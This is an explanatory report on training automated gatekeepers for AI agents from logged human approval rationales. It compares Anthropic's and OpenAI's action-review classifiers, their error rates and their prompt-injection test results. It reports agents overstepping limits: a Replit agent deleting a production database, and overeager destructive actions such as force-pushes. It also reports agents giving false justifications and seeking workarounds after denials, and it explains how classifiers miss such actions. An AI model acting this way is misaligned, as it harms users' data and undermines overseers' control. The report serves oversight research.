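# Can logged human approval rationales train reliable automated gatekeepers for AI agents?

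## What is an approval log, and what would a gatekeeper learn from it?

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. For example, an agent asked about a full disk can inspect it and then choose and delete files, whereas a chatbot would only reply with text. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by the Australian Signals Directorate with five cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, lists an agent's usual parts as a language model, external tools, data sources, a memory and some way of planning.

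The model acts through tool calls. A tool call is a short structured message that names a tool, such as a command line or a payment system, and specifies what to do with it. The model writes the message, and separate software reads it and performs the action. A person can step in at this point because the software can hold the call. An approval prompt is a request that pauses an agent until a person allows or denies one action. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found approval at runtime in 15 of the 21 production agent systems they examined. They also note that a single coding task, such as restructuring an application's login code, can trigger dozens of prompts.

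People tire of answering dozens of approval prompts, so developers have a reason to want an automated reviewer. A gatekeeper is a reviewer of this kind that approves or blocks an agent's proposed action before it runs, or escalates it to a person. It needs a standard to judge by, and one possible source is the approval log, which records past approval prompts with the action and the decision. Some logs also include a rationale, the person's written reason for allowing or denying the action.

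Nobody appears to have published a study that trains an agent gatekeeper on logged rationales, so the evidence has to come from related work on automated judges, software that predicts which permissions a person would grant, doctors who override medical alerts, and code review.

### A sample entry

In this invented log entry, a developer has asked an agent to free up space on a build server, the machine that turns a company's source code into finished software. The agent has proposed a command, and an infrastructure engineer must decide whether to approve it.

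| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| User's request | "The build server is out of disk space again. Please free some up." |
| Proposed command | `rm -rf /srv/builds/archive` |
| What the reviewer saw | The command, and one line from the agent: "Remove archived builds to free 212 GB." |
| Reviewer | Infrastructure engineer on call |
| Decision | Approved |
| Rationale | "Old build files, we can regenerate them." |
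| Time taken | 6 seconds |

The command deletes the folder called `archive` and everything in it, without asking again and without a recycle bin.

A model that learned only from the decision might learn that deletions under `/srv/builds` tend to get approved. The rationale contains a principle that would also apply to other folders and commands, which is that files the company can regenerate are safe to delete. It also implies that finding something irreplaceable in the folder would have been a reason to reject the deletion.

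A more general argument for collecting reasons is that a rationale is one of the few places where somebody might write down facts missing from the original request. Wang and colleagues argue that some security decisions depend on such facts about the user's situation, and that no model can supply them, however capable it is. For example, "Please free some up" leaves open which files the company can do without.

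But the engineer answered in six seconds, without seeing a list of the folder's contents. They may have known the server well, or they may have guessed from the word "archived". The log entry would look the same in either case, and a model trained on many such entries could learn to give "we can regenerate them" as a reason for any deletion that looks like routine cleanup.

### Who asks for reasons

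The most direct request for rationales is in *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, guidance from AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business. It tells customers to log every oversight decision with the reviewer's identity, the rationale and a timestamp. It also says the reviewer should see the action, the agent's reasoning, an assessment of the impact and the history of what the agent has done so far. The engineer in the sample had only the command and a single line of explanation.

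AWS would have people approve only high-risk or irreversible actions. Low-risk, reversible actions run on their own, and medium-risk actions run while an operator is notified. An automated filter removes actions that break a stated policy before any person sees them, which leaves the ambiguous cases for human review. This is a reasonable use of reviewers' attention, but it makes the log an unrepresentative sample. A gatekeeper trained on the log alone would get few examples of routine work or flagrant violations.

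In a companion page, *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, AWS asks builders to record when the system notified the reviewer and when the reviewer responded. The difference between those times is the six seconds in the sample. The software that pauses and resumes the agent keeps its own history, but AWS tells builders to add the reviewer's identity and rationale from the separate application where the reviewer clicks the button. If nobody connects the two records, the reasons are easy to lose.

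Two other practices on that page affect how to read a log. When no reviewer responds in time, the system should fall back to something safe, typically blocking the action. A reviewer may also grant standing permission for a narrow pattern of operations, after which matching operations run without a new prompt. A log can therefore contain blocks that no person decided on, and actions that ran under a permission granted weeks earlier without individual review. Anyone preparing training data would need to separate these from decisions a reviewer made about a specific action.

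AWS wants the records for audit and compliance. Microsoft's *Build active learning from human feedback*, a training module about a fictional retailer, uses human decisions to improve the agent. A manager who rejects the agent's proposal must choose a category, such as a wrong reading of policy or an action outside the agent's authority. Approvals need no explanation, although the manager may add a comment on an unusual case. Each month the retailer's software collects the rejections with a clear rationale and turns a sample of them into test cases that any new version of the agent's instructions must pass. The standard for "clear" is low, since Microsoft's example code accepts any category except "other", or any comment of more than 20 characters.

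One of Microsoft's invented comments shows how good a rationale can be. An agent proposes to refund the list price of a discounted product, and the manager writes that the refund should be $79.99, the price the customer paid, not $129.99. The comment identifies the mistake and gives the right answer, and a stranger could easily infer the rule and apply it to the next discounted return.

The module handles approvals differently. It takes an approval to mean that the proposal was correct, and it turns only rejections into test cases. If builders follow this design, their logs will probably contain far fewer reasons for approving than for rejecting, and the rationale in the sample entry would be optional. A gatekeeper would then have many examples of why people reject actions, but very few of what makes a risky-looking action acceptable.

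Coding agents' logs can contain even less. Anthropic documents a log event for each permission decision in Claude Code, its coding agent. The event records the time, the tool's name, "accept" or "reject", and a code for the source of the decision, such as a configuration file or a user. It has no field for a reason. Niemi, writing for the software company Elastic, adds that this logging is off until someone enables it, and that it hides user prompts and the details of tool calls by default. Under those defaults, the sample entry would contain only a time, the name of the command-line tool, "accept" and a code, without the command itself. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes an export for its own coding agent that can include user prompts, approval decisions and tool results, which would at least keep the developer's request near the decision.

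Government guidance mostly covers the agent's reasons and omits the reviewer's. The Australian Signals Directorate wants human approval for actions where an error would have serious consequences, such as deleting critical records. It also recommends logging the agent's tool use, internal reasoning and decisions, but it does not ask approvers to explain their decisions. In its *Agentic AI addendum introduction*, part of an Australian government standard, the Digital Transformation Agency likewise asks for auditable logs of the agent's reasoning to support human review and approval. By contrast, Singapore's framework for agents suggests that organisations audit how effective their human approvals are, according to Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations*.

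The EU's AI Act imposes no general duty to write down reasons, even for systems it classes as high-risk. *Article 12* requires these systems to record events automatically, and *Article 26* requires the organisations using them to keep those logs for at least six months. *Article 14* requires that the people overseeing the systems can override and stop them. Under a 2026 amendment, these rules apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside regulated products. The National Law Review lists employment, credit assessment and critical infrastructure among the areas where the rules cover stand-alone systems.

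### Two kinds of error

A gatekeeper can make two kinds of error. A false approval lets through a dangerous or unwanted action, and a false block stops a harmless, wanted one. Recall is the share of dangerous actions that the gatekeeper blocks.

Overall accuracy is a nearly useless measure of a gatekeeper when dangerous actions are rare. Suppose agents propose 1,000 actions in a week and 10 of them are dangerous. A gatekeeper that blocks 8 of the 10 has a recall of 80% and makes two false approvals. If it also blocks 50 of the 990 harmless actions, its false block rate is about 5% and its overall accuracy is about 95%. A gatekeeper that approves everything has an accuracy of 99%, even though its recall is zero.

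The two errors also differ in severity. A false block usually causes a delay while the agent tries another route or a person reads the request and lets it through. These delays add up, and Wang and colleagues point out that blocking legitimate actions without explanation erodes users' trust. People may then switch the gatekeeper off and lose its protection. A false approval can cause permanent loss. In July 2025 an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a production database, the live data behind a running service. Wang and colleagues attribute the loss to settings that gave the agent write access to live systems during a development task.

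A gatekeeper should block an action when approving it has the higher expected loss. Let *p* be the probability that the action is dangerous, *A* the loss from a false approval and *B* the loss from a false block. Approving has an expected loss of *pA* and blocking has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*B*, so the gatekeeper should block whenever *p* is greater than *B*/(*A* + *B*).

If losing the wrong files in the sample would waste 200 hours of work and a needless block would waste six minutes, or 0.1 hours, the threshold is 0.1/200.1, or about one in 2,000. The engineer should then have approved only if they were more than 99.9% sure that the folder held nothing important. Escalation helps here because a person might need only two minutes to check the folder, which is better than approving blindly or refusing outright.

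The log contains neither *A* nor *B*. The engineer somehow traded one off against the other in those six seconds, perhaps poorly, and a model that copies the decision also copies that trade-off.

### What a developer could do with the log

A developer could use these records in roughly four ways. The first is to train a model to copy the decisions, so that it approves commands like those people approved before. The model could also learn to produce the reasons, such as "old build files, we can regenerate them", before it gives a verdict. Or the developer could let the model compose its own reasons and reward it when they match the reviewer's, for example when they address whether anyone can regenerate the files. Finally, the developer could extract written rules from the log, such as "allow the deletion of build output that the server can recreate", which people can read and correct before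 a gatekeeper applies them.

Whichever of these a developer chooses, calling the resulting gatekeeper "reliable" can mean that it agrees with past reviewers' decisions or that it is safe, in that it stops the actions that should be stopped. The two meanings would be the same if past reviewers were always right.

If the `archive` folder held only files that the server could rebuild overnight, the approval was correct, and a gatekeeper that learned to approve such commands would be safe and agree with the engineer. But if the folder also held the only copies of installers for old versions that some customers still run, the engineer made a false approval. The log entry is the same in both cases, including the six seconds. In the second case, a gatekeeper that approves the command is still scored as correct against the log, and one that blocks it, or first asks for a list of the folder's contents,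 is scored as wrong.

A developer can measure agreement from the log alone, by hiding some past decisions from the gatekeeper and checking whether it reproduces them. Measuring safety requires information from outside the log, such as a careful second review of the same action or a record of what happened after the command ran. In this case, somebody would have to look in the folder before the command ran or hear from a customer afterwards.

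## How do automated reviewers decide today, and do any learn from past approvals?

Anthropic's auto mode and OpenAI's Auto-review are gatekeepers for the companies' coding agents. In each, a language model compares the agent's proposed action with a written policy and the user's request. Neither company says it trained this model on people's past approvals, with or without written reasons. The closest published attempt to learn from such decisions is an academic model that predicts which personal data a user would let an agent share.

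### How auto mode handles an action

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced auto mode in March as an optional preview. By November, new Claude Code terminal sessions on every plan started in auto mode unless someone had chosen another setting.

When the agent proposes an action, Claude Code first looks for a fixed rule that applies, such as a user's rule that always allows a certain test command. Auto mode ignores very broad rules, such as one that allows any Python program, because a Python program can do almost anything. If no rule applies, Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit those in its working folder, with a few exceptions. Most other actions, including shell commands and network requests, go to the classifier, a second language model that reviews them in the user's place. Anthropic uses Claude Sonnet 5 for this by default, and in many sessions the review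 now runs on Anthropic's servers.

The classifier reads the user's messages, most of the agent's tool calls and the project's standing instructions. It doesn't read the agent's explanations or the results of the tool calls. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives two reasons for hiding them. An agent can produce a persuasive but false justification, such as claiming that the user already approved a deletion. And a file or web page may contain instructions an attacker put there to hijack the agent, which is called prompt injection.

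Anthropic tried other combinations of inputs. When it added the agent's messages and the tool results, the classifier got worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user wanted. When the classifier saw only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

The policy is a list of rules in ordinary English, and Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* gives their order of precedence. Hard denies always block an action, and the built-in one covers sending data to outsiders. Soft denies block destructive actions unless an exception applies or the user has asked for that exact action. For example, "force-push this branch" authorises a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of a project's code, but a general request such as "clean up the repo" does not.

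The default rules also block the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session. The classifier should therefore block `rm -rf /srv/builds/archive`, the command in the sample log entry, because the developer asked only for some free space. It should allow the same command if the developer told the agent to delete that folder. Neither decision depends on what the folder contains. The engineer's rationale was about whether the company could replace the files, whereas auto mode's decision depends mostly on whether the user authorised the deletion. An administrator could add the engineer's point to the policy as an exception for build files that the server can regenerate.

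In most sessions, when the classifier blocks an action, it returns the name of the rule it matched, such as "Data Exfiltration", with no written explanation. The agent then looks for a safer route. The user can open a list of blocked actions and approve one to be retried. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to showing approval prompts. A company that saved these blocks would have a log of actions, decisions and rule names, but few reasons.

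### How Auto-review handles an action

OpenAI's Codex works inside a sandbox, an environment that limits which files the agent can change and whether it can reach the internet. The Auto-review feature examines an action only when the agent asks to go beyond those limits. OpenAI's documentation, *Auto-review*, describes the reviewer as a second Codex agent whose only job is to judge that request.

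This reviewer gets more information than Anthropic's classifier. It reads a shortened transcript that includes the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls with their results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also run read-only checks, although it rarely does. In the sample case, it could list the archive folder's contents before deciding, which the engineer did not do. But if the company had already included `/srv/builds` among the folders the agent may change, the deletion would run without review.

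The policy is in Codex's open-source code, and companies and individual users can adapt it. It requires the reviewer to block actions such as sending private data to untrusted destinations, searching for passwords, broadly weakening security, and taking destructive steps with a significant risk of permanent damage. An explicit request from the user can make a risky action acceptable, as it can in auto mode.

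Auto-review returns a decision and a rationale written by the model. After a denial, Codex passes the rationale to the agent and tells it not to reach the same result by a workaround. The agent must find a materially safer option or ask the user. Codex ends the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or after ten among the last 50 reviews in that turn. A user can overrule a denial, but only for one retry of that exact action. The reviewer also checks the retry and can deny it again if the policy doesn't let users overrule that kind of denial.

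*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates the effect of automated review with 10,000 agent actions from use inside OpenAI. The agent carried out 9,280 of them within the sandbox and asked permission for the other 720. The automated reviewer, answering in place of a person, approved 713 and denied seven. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

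The two reviewers read different material, which matters for training a gatekeeper on human decisions. The engineer in the sample may have relied on the agent's one-line description of the command, which a gatekeeper like Anthropic's would not be given. A gatekeeper trained on the engineer's approval might therefore have to learn the decision without the evidence that led to it.

### What the published error rates measure

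The first version of auto mode ran on an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and reviewed actions in two stages. A fast filter gave a yes-or-no answer and leaned towards blocking. If the filter flagged an action, the model looked at the same material again and reasoned in writing before deciding. Anthropic tested the filter alone and the two stages together.

| Test | Error counted | Filter alone | Both stages |
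| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions | False blocks | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | False approvals | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | False approvals | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false blocks, but it also lets more dangerous actions through. If 10 in every 10,000 actions are dangerous, adding it would prevent about 810 false blocks and cause about one more false approval. That is worthwhile only if a false approval does less than roughly 800 times as much harm as a false block. For the sample deletion, a false approval was assumed to waste 200 hours and a false block six minutes, a ratio of 2,000, so the filter alone would be the better choice. Most dangerous actions probably do less harm than that, and a false block often only makes the agent retry, so Anthropic's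 choice may be right for ordinary coding. But the company had to choose the trade-off, because the error rates alone don't determine it.

The 17% is the most informative figure in the table, because it comes from real mistakes by an agent that was trying to help. But it is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic also tuned the first stage on the same cases, so the results may be somewhat better than they would be on new ones.

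In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. It treated "clean up the PR", a request to tidy a proposed code change, as permission to force-push, or took one earlier approval of a similar action as permission for the next. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

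A person's rationale might help with this sort of error. From an approval alone, a later reviewer can't tell how far the permission extends. A reason such as "Yes, because nobody else uses this branch" makes that clear, along with when the permission would no longer apply. No one has shown that training on such reasons would reduce these misses, though they do indicate what a useful reason would have to contain.

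Extra information has already helped auto mode's classifier catch deliberate attacks. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode with synthetic attacks. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository is public and whether it holds unsaved work. The miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had seen some of the attacks in that test set, but the classifier also improved on attacks that Apollo had withheld.

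### Why OpenAI measures usability and safety separately

Trębacz and colleagues tested usability on requests that users inside OpenAI had approved in March 2026. Auto-review would have approved 99.1% of them. To test safety, they built synthetic cases that should be denied. Auto-review denied 90.3% of the cases in which an overeager agent would have transferred data unintentionally, weakened security or done something irreversible.

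Neither figure would mean much alone, since a reviewer could score 100% on the first by approving everything and 100% on the second by denying everything. The company can't get both figures from its own traffic alone, because too few dangerous actions occur there to test the reviewer properly. It can add synthetic cases, which come with intended answers, but real accidents may be harder to recognise than invented ones.

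The usability test measures agreement with past decisions, so it counts careless approvals as correct. In some of the 0.9% of cases where the reviewer and user disagreed, the reviewer could have been right.

The 90.3% recall is not directly comparable with auto mode's catch rate of about 83%, because the first was measured on synthetic cases and the second on real overeager actions. The two companies' agents and policies also differed.

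Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired, ran both products on the same prompt injection attacks, trying 72 scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Without a gatekeeper, an average of 0.09% of attacks succeeded on the Claude models, compared with 19.03% on GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the gap therefore came from the agents, and the test provides little evidence about which gatekeeper is better. Auto-review faced far more attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and it stopped more than two-thirds of them.

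OpenAI's April figures may also be out of date. Trębacz and colleagues used GPT-5.4 Thinking as the reviewer, and Anthropic notes that OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review around the end of July. More recent figures, from September, cover agents that operate a computer through its screen. Tenten, a site for software developers, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol showed unintended behaviour in 22.0% of OpenAI's internal tests, and in 4.3% with Auto-review switched on, a fall of about four-fifths. For the newer GPT-6 Astra, the rate fell by only a quarter, from 2.4% to 1.8%. The failures that remain in a more careful agent may also be harder for a reviewer to detect, although a difference of 0.6 percentage points could have other explanations.

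### Does auto mode prevent harm in real use?

Anthropic has also compared sessions in which people approved the actions themselves with sessions in auto mode. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe any harm was and, separately, on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity score of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a production database.

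Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The gap persisted at every severity level Anthropic tested. This evidence is useful because it comes from real projects where people had something to lose, but it doesn't establish that auto mode caused the difference.

Users chose their own mode, and they may have chosen manual approval for riskier work. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. Users who followed that advice would have moved some of the most dangerous tasks into the manual group, which would then show more serious harm even if both kinds of review worked equally well. The comparison could also be biased in the other direction, because auto mode lets an agent work for longer without stopping, which gives it more opportunities to do damage in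 a single session.

The gap Anthropic found could also come from how sessions were flagged. Imagine 1,000 sessions in each mode, with serious harm in six of each. If the safety systems flagged 100 manual sessions and 250 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates of serious harm among flagged sessions would be 6% and 2.4%. That is almost the gap Anthropic found, even though the two modes in this example are equally safe. Ruling this out would require knowing how many sessions each mode had and how many the systems flagged.

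The grades also came from a model. If the grader and the classifier tend to miss the same kinds of harm, the comparison would make auto mode look better than it is. A separate experiment with 1,053 paid testers avoided self-selection and also favoured auto mode, but the testers were not working on their own projects.

### What the companies do with past decisions

Anthropic describes using human denials for testing. Some of the 52 overeager actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action. Anthropic also adjusted the first-stage filter against that set, so those refusals had some influence on the gatekeeper's behavior, but this is very different from training a model on thousands of logged decisions. Anthropic describes the gatekeeper as a general-purpose Claude model with a long set of instructions, and it doesn't say whether any approval data went into that model's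 training.

OpenAI discloses no more than that. *Purpose-Built Agent Models* (Vaughan, 2026) notes that a change to the Codex code in April 2026 replaced the reviewing model's name, `gpt-5.4`, with `codex-auto-review`. Although the new name suggests a model built for reviewing, it may at first have been only a new label for the same model, since Trębacz and colleagues still described the reviewer as GPT-5.4 Thinking two weeks later. In either case, we can't tell from the name what data the model was trained on.

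Both products offer ways to use history without retraining a model. Claude Code has a setup command that drafts additions to the policy from recent sessions, which the user can accept or discard. It collects the names of commands, servers and storage locations, but Anthropic says it never reads the user's messages from those sessions, so the draft would miss a user's explanation there of why a deletion was safe. OpenAI saves transcripts of Auto-review's decisions on the user's computer and suggests that users ask Codex to analyse them before changing the policy. Those transcripts contain the reviewing model's reasons for its own decisions.

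OpenAI also advises users to adjust the sandbox if too many routine actions need review, rather than teach the reviewer to keep approving them. This applies to any gatekeeper trained on approvals, because a log full of approvals for harmless network requests would mostly teach a model that requests to leave the sandbox are fine.

No published gatekeeper for AI agents appears to have learned from people's logged rationales. The closest evidence comes from a study that used only people's decisions.

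### Predicting what a user would allow

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, built a model that predicts whether a user would let an agent share a given piece of personal data. They studied only access to data, not actions such as deleting files. They recruited 205 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and asked them to imagine training a personal assistant.

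Each participant answered 20 permission questions about tasks such as booking travel or preparing taxes. For each piece of data the assistant requested, they could choose to share it always, share it this time, withhold it this time, or never share it. In five questions, the researchers included data that the task didn't need, to see what people would do when the assistant made a mistake.

The model combines two methods. The first is collaborative filtering, which many services use to recommend films. It starts with a table of users' answers that has a row for each user and a column for each kind of request, with most cells empty. The software learns a list of numbers for each user and each kind of request, so that users who gave similar answers have similar lists. To predict a missing answer, it multiplies each number in the user's list by the matching number in the request's list and adds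 up the results. If the total is above a threshold, it predicts that the user would share the data.

This works only for kinds of requests that are already in the table. The researchers therefore added in-context learning, in which a language model receives examples in its prompt and needs no retraining. They gave OpenAI's o3-mini the user's earlier decisions, the collaborative filter's most confident predictions, and a description of the user that included age range, education and attitudes to privacy. The model then predicted "share" or "don't share" for a new request and gave a confidence score.

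Wu and colleagues tested the model by dividing the questions into five groups and predicting the answers in each group from those in the other four. The combined model was right 85.1% of the time, compared with 83.3% for the collaborative filter alone and 84.4% for the language model with only the user's own history, so combining the two added little to overall accuracy.

The score looks less impressive beside that of a program that always predicts "share", which would have been right 69.3% of the time because 5,244 of the 7,563 decisions in the test data were permissions to share. Without any history of the user's decisions, the model reached only 66.9%. With the user's answers to just one to four earlier questions, it reached 77.7%, a gain of 10.8 percentage points, which shows that it learned something from past decisions.

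Accuracy rose to 94.4% when the researchers counted only high-confidence predictions, but these covered just 25.9% of the requests. This could work well for a gatekeeper, which can decide the clear cases and escalate the rest to the user. Such a gatekeeper would remove about a quarter of the prompts, far fewer than Auto-review does, although the two systems handle quite different requests.

When the model had to decide every case, it approved 15.2% of the requests that people had refused. A security team would probably not accept that rate for dangerous commands. The test data was also easier than real use in one respect, because the researchers kept only the "always" and "never" answers. Participants gave those answers for less than half of the data that the tasks needed. For the rest, they wanted the assistant to ask again, and those decisions may well depend most on the circumstances.

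### Accurate predictions of bad decisions

The model was built to predict each participant's choices, including those the researchers considered mistakes. At least once, 97% of participants shared data that a task didn't need. When people wrongly believed that unnecessary data was needed, they shared it about 78% of the time. They unnecessarily shared one harmless but ambiguous item, the name of a workspace in an office chat program, in 88.9% of cases.

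The 85.1% measures how well the model predicts people's choices, whether or not those choices are good. This limitation matters less where permission is a matter of taste. If someone is happy for an assistant to know their favourite films, no further fact could make that decision wrong. In the sample log entry, the contents of the archive folder could make the decision wrong.

The model did worst where people disagreed most, and those were often the sensitive cases. It predicted decisions about hobbies and fitness goals perfectly, but its accuracy on payment details was only 59.1%. Most of those errors were refusals to share data that the user would have shared, which is the safer kind of error. The model also did poorly on people whose choices varied between areas of life. It was right only 49% of the time about one participant, who shared data freely for travel, health and smart-home tasks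 but tended to refuse in finance, shopping and social life.

Wu and colleagues suspect that the model had seen too many decisions from one set of areas and applied the pattern to the other. A sentence from the participant, such as "I don't mind sharing things that can't cost me money", might have prevented some of those errors by stating where the pattern stops applying. The researchers did not collect written reasons for individual decisions, so their data can't be used to test this.

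## How can a written reason be used to train a model?

Before a reason such as "Old build files, we can regenerate them" can be used in training, a developer must decide how to use it. The developer can ask reviewers to mark the evidence behind their decisions, train a language model to write the reason along with the verdict, or show the model past reasons alongside a new case. The developer can also use the reason as a standard for rewarding the model's own reasoning. None of the tests below involved an agent's actions. The closest ones trained classifiers to recognise unsafe prompts, and many used reasons that another language model had written.

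### Marking the evidence

In *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) trained a classifier to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. It gave each word a weight and added up the weights in a review. One of the researchers highlighted the phrases that justified labelling each review positive or negative. For every highlight, the team copied the review without that phrase and required the classifier to be less confident about the copy. This discouraged it from relying on irrelevant words, such as the name of an actor who happened to appear in good films.

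In the sample log entry, the engineer might have highlighted "archived builds" in the agent's one-line explanation. Let *x* represent the words in the entry, *x′* the same entry without the highlighted words, *w* the weights, and *y* the decision, which is +1 for an approval and −1 for a denial. The constraint is:

*w* · (*x* − *x′*) · *y* ≥ *μ*(1 − *ξ*)

The left side is how far the score for the recorded decision falls when the highlighted words disappear. *μ* is the fall the developer wants, and *ξ* lets the classifier miss that target at a cost. If the entry scores 1.1 for approval with the highlight and 0.3 without it, the fall is 0.8, which satisfies a *μ* of 0.5. Training looks for the weights that minimise:

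½‖*w*‖² + *C* Σ*ξ*ᵢ + *C*′ Σ*ξ*ᵢⱼ

The first term keeps the weights small. The *ξ*ᵢ penalise wrong or low-confidence answers on the original entries, the *ξ*ᵢⱼ penalise violations of the highlight constraint, and *C* and *C*′ set the strength of each penalty.

With 1,600 training reviews, the highlights raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%, which removed about a third of the errors. Highlighting only half of the reviews gave 91.7%. Most annotators took about twice as long to highlight and classify a review as to classify it alone, so 800 highlighted reviews took about as much work as 1,600 plain ones. Training on the 800 highlighted reviews gave 89.3% accuracy, slightly better than the 88.5% from the 1,600 plain ones.

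Later gains have been smaller. *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?* (Strout, Zhang and Mooney, 2019) used the same reviews to train neural networks that learn which sentences to emphasise. Human highlights raised accuracy from 88.5% to 90.0%, a difference of three reviews in a test set of 200.

In *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability of clinical text classification models?*, Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025) used data closer to an approval log: passages that specialists had highlighted while checking software that identifies where a cancer started. A specialist who rejected the software's answer entered the right one and marked the supporting text. The better of the two models tested had an accuracy of 90.0% without the highlights and 90.4% with 96,679 highlighted passages added as extra training examples. Adding the same number of ordinary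 labelled reports instead gave 90.8%. A busy approval log gains new decisions every day anyway, so reviewers' time may be better spent deciding carefully than marking evidence.

Many log entries will have no reason, but this doesn't rule the method out. The classifier in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) learns from verdicts and marked words, and when an example has no marks, it learns from the verdict alone. It still learned useful patterns when only 20% of the examples had marks. However, the researchers chose those examples at random, whereas a company that follows Microsoft's design would have reasons mainly for its rejections.

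A highlight can also point only to something already in the entry. Nothing in the command shows that the company can regenerate the files. Highlighting "archived builds" would train the gatekeeper to rely on a description the agent wrote, which is the kind of text Anthropic hides from its classifier.

### Writing the reason before or after the verdict

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. During training, it learns to give a higher probability to each token in the examples. A developer can therefore simply add the reason to each example, either before or after the verdict:

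- Reason first: *p*(reason | action) × *p*(verdict | action, reason)
- Verdict first: *p*(verdict | action) × *p*(reason | action, verdict)

Both products equal the joint probability of the reason and verdict given the action, *p*(reason, verdict | action). The training loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, so it is the sum of a loss for the reason and a loss for the verdict in either order, but the two orders produce different gatekeepers.

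When the reason comes before the verdict, the model learns to write "Old build files, we can regenerate them" when it sees the command, and then to approve based on that sentence. It cannot check whether the sentence is true, and a false reason can lead it to a wrong verdict.

If the model is trained to write the verdict before the reason, it learns to approve from the command alone and justify the approval afterwards. The reason can't affect the verdict when the gatekeeper is running, so it can only help by changing the model's weights during training. Zaidan and colleagues suggested a training objective of this form in 2007. They argued that a model might reproduce people's answers while relying on the wrong features, and that training it to predict people's rationales as well would push it towards the right ones.

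Putting the reason before the answer often lowers accuracy. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, trained a model with and without reasons before the answers on 18 tasks, including maths problems, sorting news by topic and judging sentiment. With reasons, accuracy rose by more than 40% on four sets of maths problems but fell on 11 tasks. The losses disappeared when the researchers replaced the reasons with blank tokens of the same length, so the content of the reasons must have caused them. They also examined 100 cases that only the reason-trained model got wrong. Its reasoning was illogical in 57 and did little more than repeat the question in another 23.

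Calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right, was better with reasons on 12 of the 18 tasks. Zhu and colleagues sorted the answers into ten bands by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands, weighting each band by its number of answers. If a model is 90% confident in 100 verdicts and 70 are right, the gap in that band is 20 percentage points. A gatekeeper needs good calibration to escalate the right actions. But the researchers measured confidence by drawing ten answers and counting how many agreed, which is too coarse for the sample deletion, where the gatekeeper should block if the risk is above one in 2,000.

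GPT-3.5 wrote these reasons, and the main model was Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, which is small and now old. Reasons from engineers might work better, and so might a newer model. *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (Shi, Bian and colleagues, 2025) tested models of up to 32 billion parameters on Chinese-language tasks, though again with machine-written reasons. The table gives average accuracy across five tasks.

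| What the model learned to write | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verdict only | 88.5% | 91.4% |
| Reason, then verdict | 80.0% | 87.0% |
| Verdict, then reason | 84.4% | 89.9% |
| Verdict and reason as separate tasks | 88.8% | 91.8% |

Shi and colleagues attribute the drops in performance to the length of the reasons. Training usually averages the loss over all tokens, so a one-token verdict followed by a 34-token reason gets less than 3% of the weight. They instead averaged the loss over the verdict tokens and the reason tokens separately, then added the two averages. This beat verdict-only training at every model size in the table, but only by 0.3 or 0.4 percentage points. On kinds of task left out of training, the 7-billion-parameter model gained between 0.5 and 2.4 points. Those larger gains may matter more for a gatekeeper, which will have to judge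 commands that nobody has reviewed before.

Putting the verdict first had a more favourable result in a test on prompt safety. Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026), in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, trained a 400-million-parameter model to label prompts safe or unsafe. They varied what came after the verdict in the training examples. The accuracy below is the average of the share of unsafe prompts the model caught and the share of safe prompts it let through. The last column covers a separate set of harmless prompts that look harmful.

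| Text after the verdict | Accuracy | Harmless prompts blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 78.7% | 66.0% |
| The same sentence every time | 78.2% | 58.1% |
| A reason written for any other prompt | 80.3% | 44.3% |
| A reason written for another prompt with the same verdict | 81.1% | 40.7% |
| The prompt's own reason | 82.7% | 29.1% |

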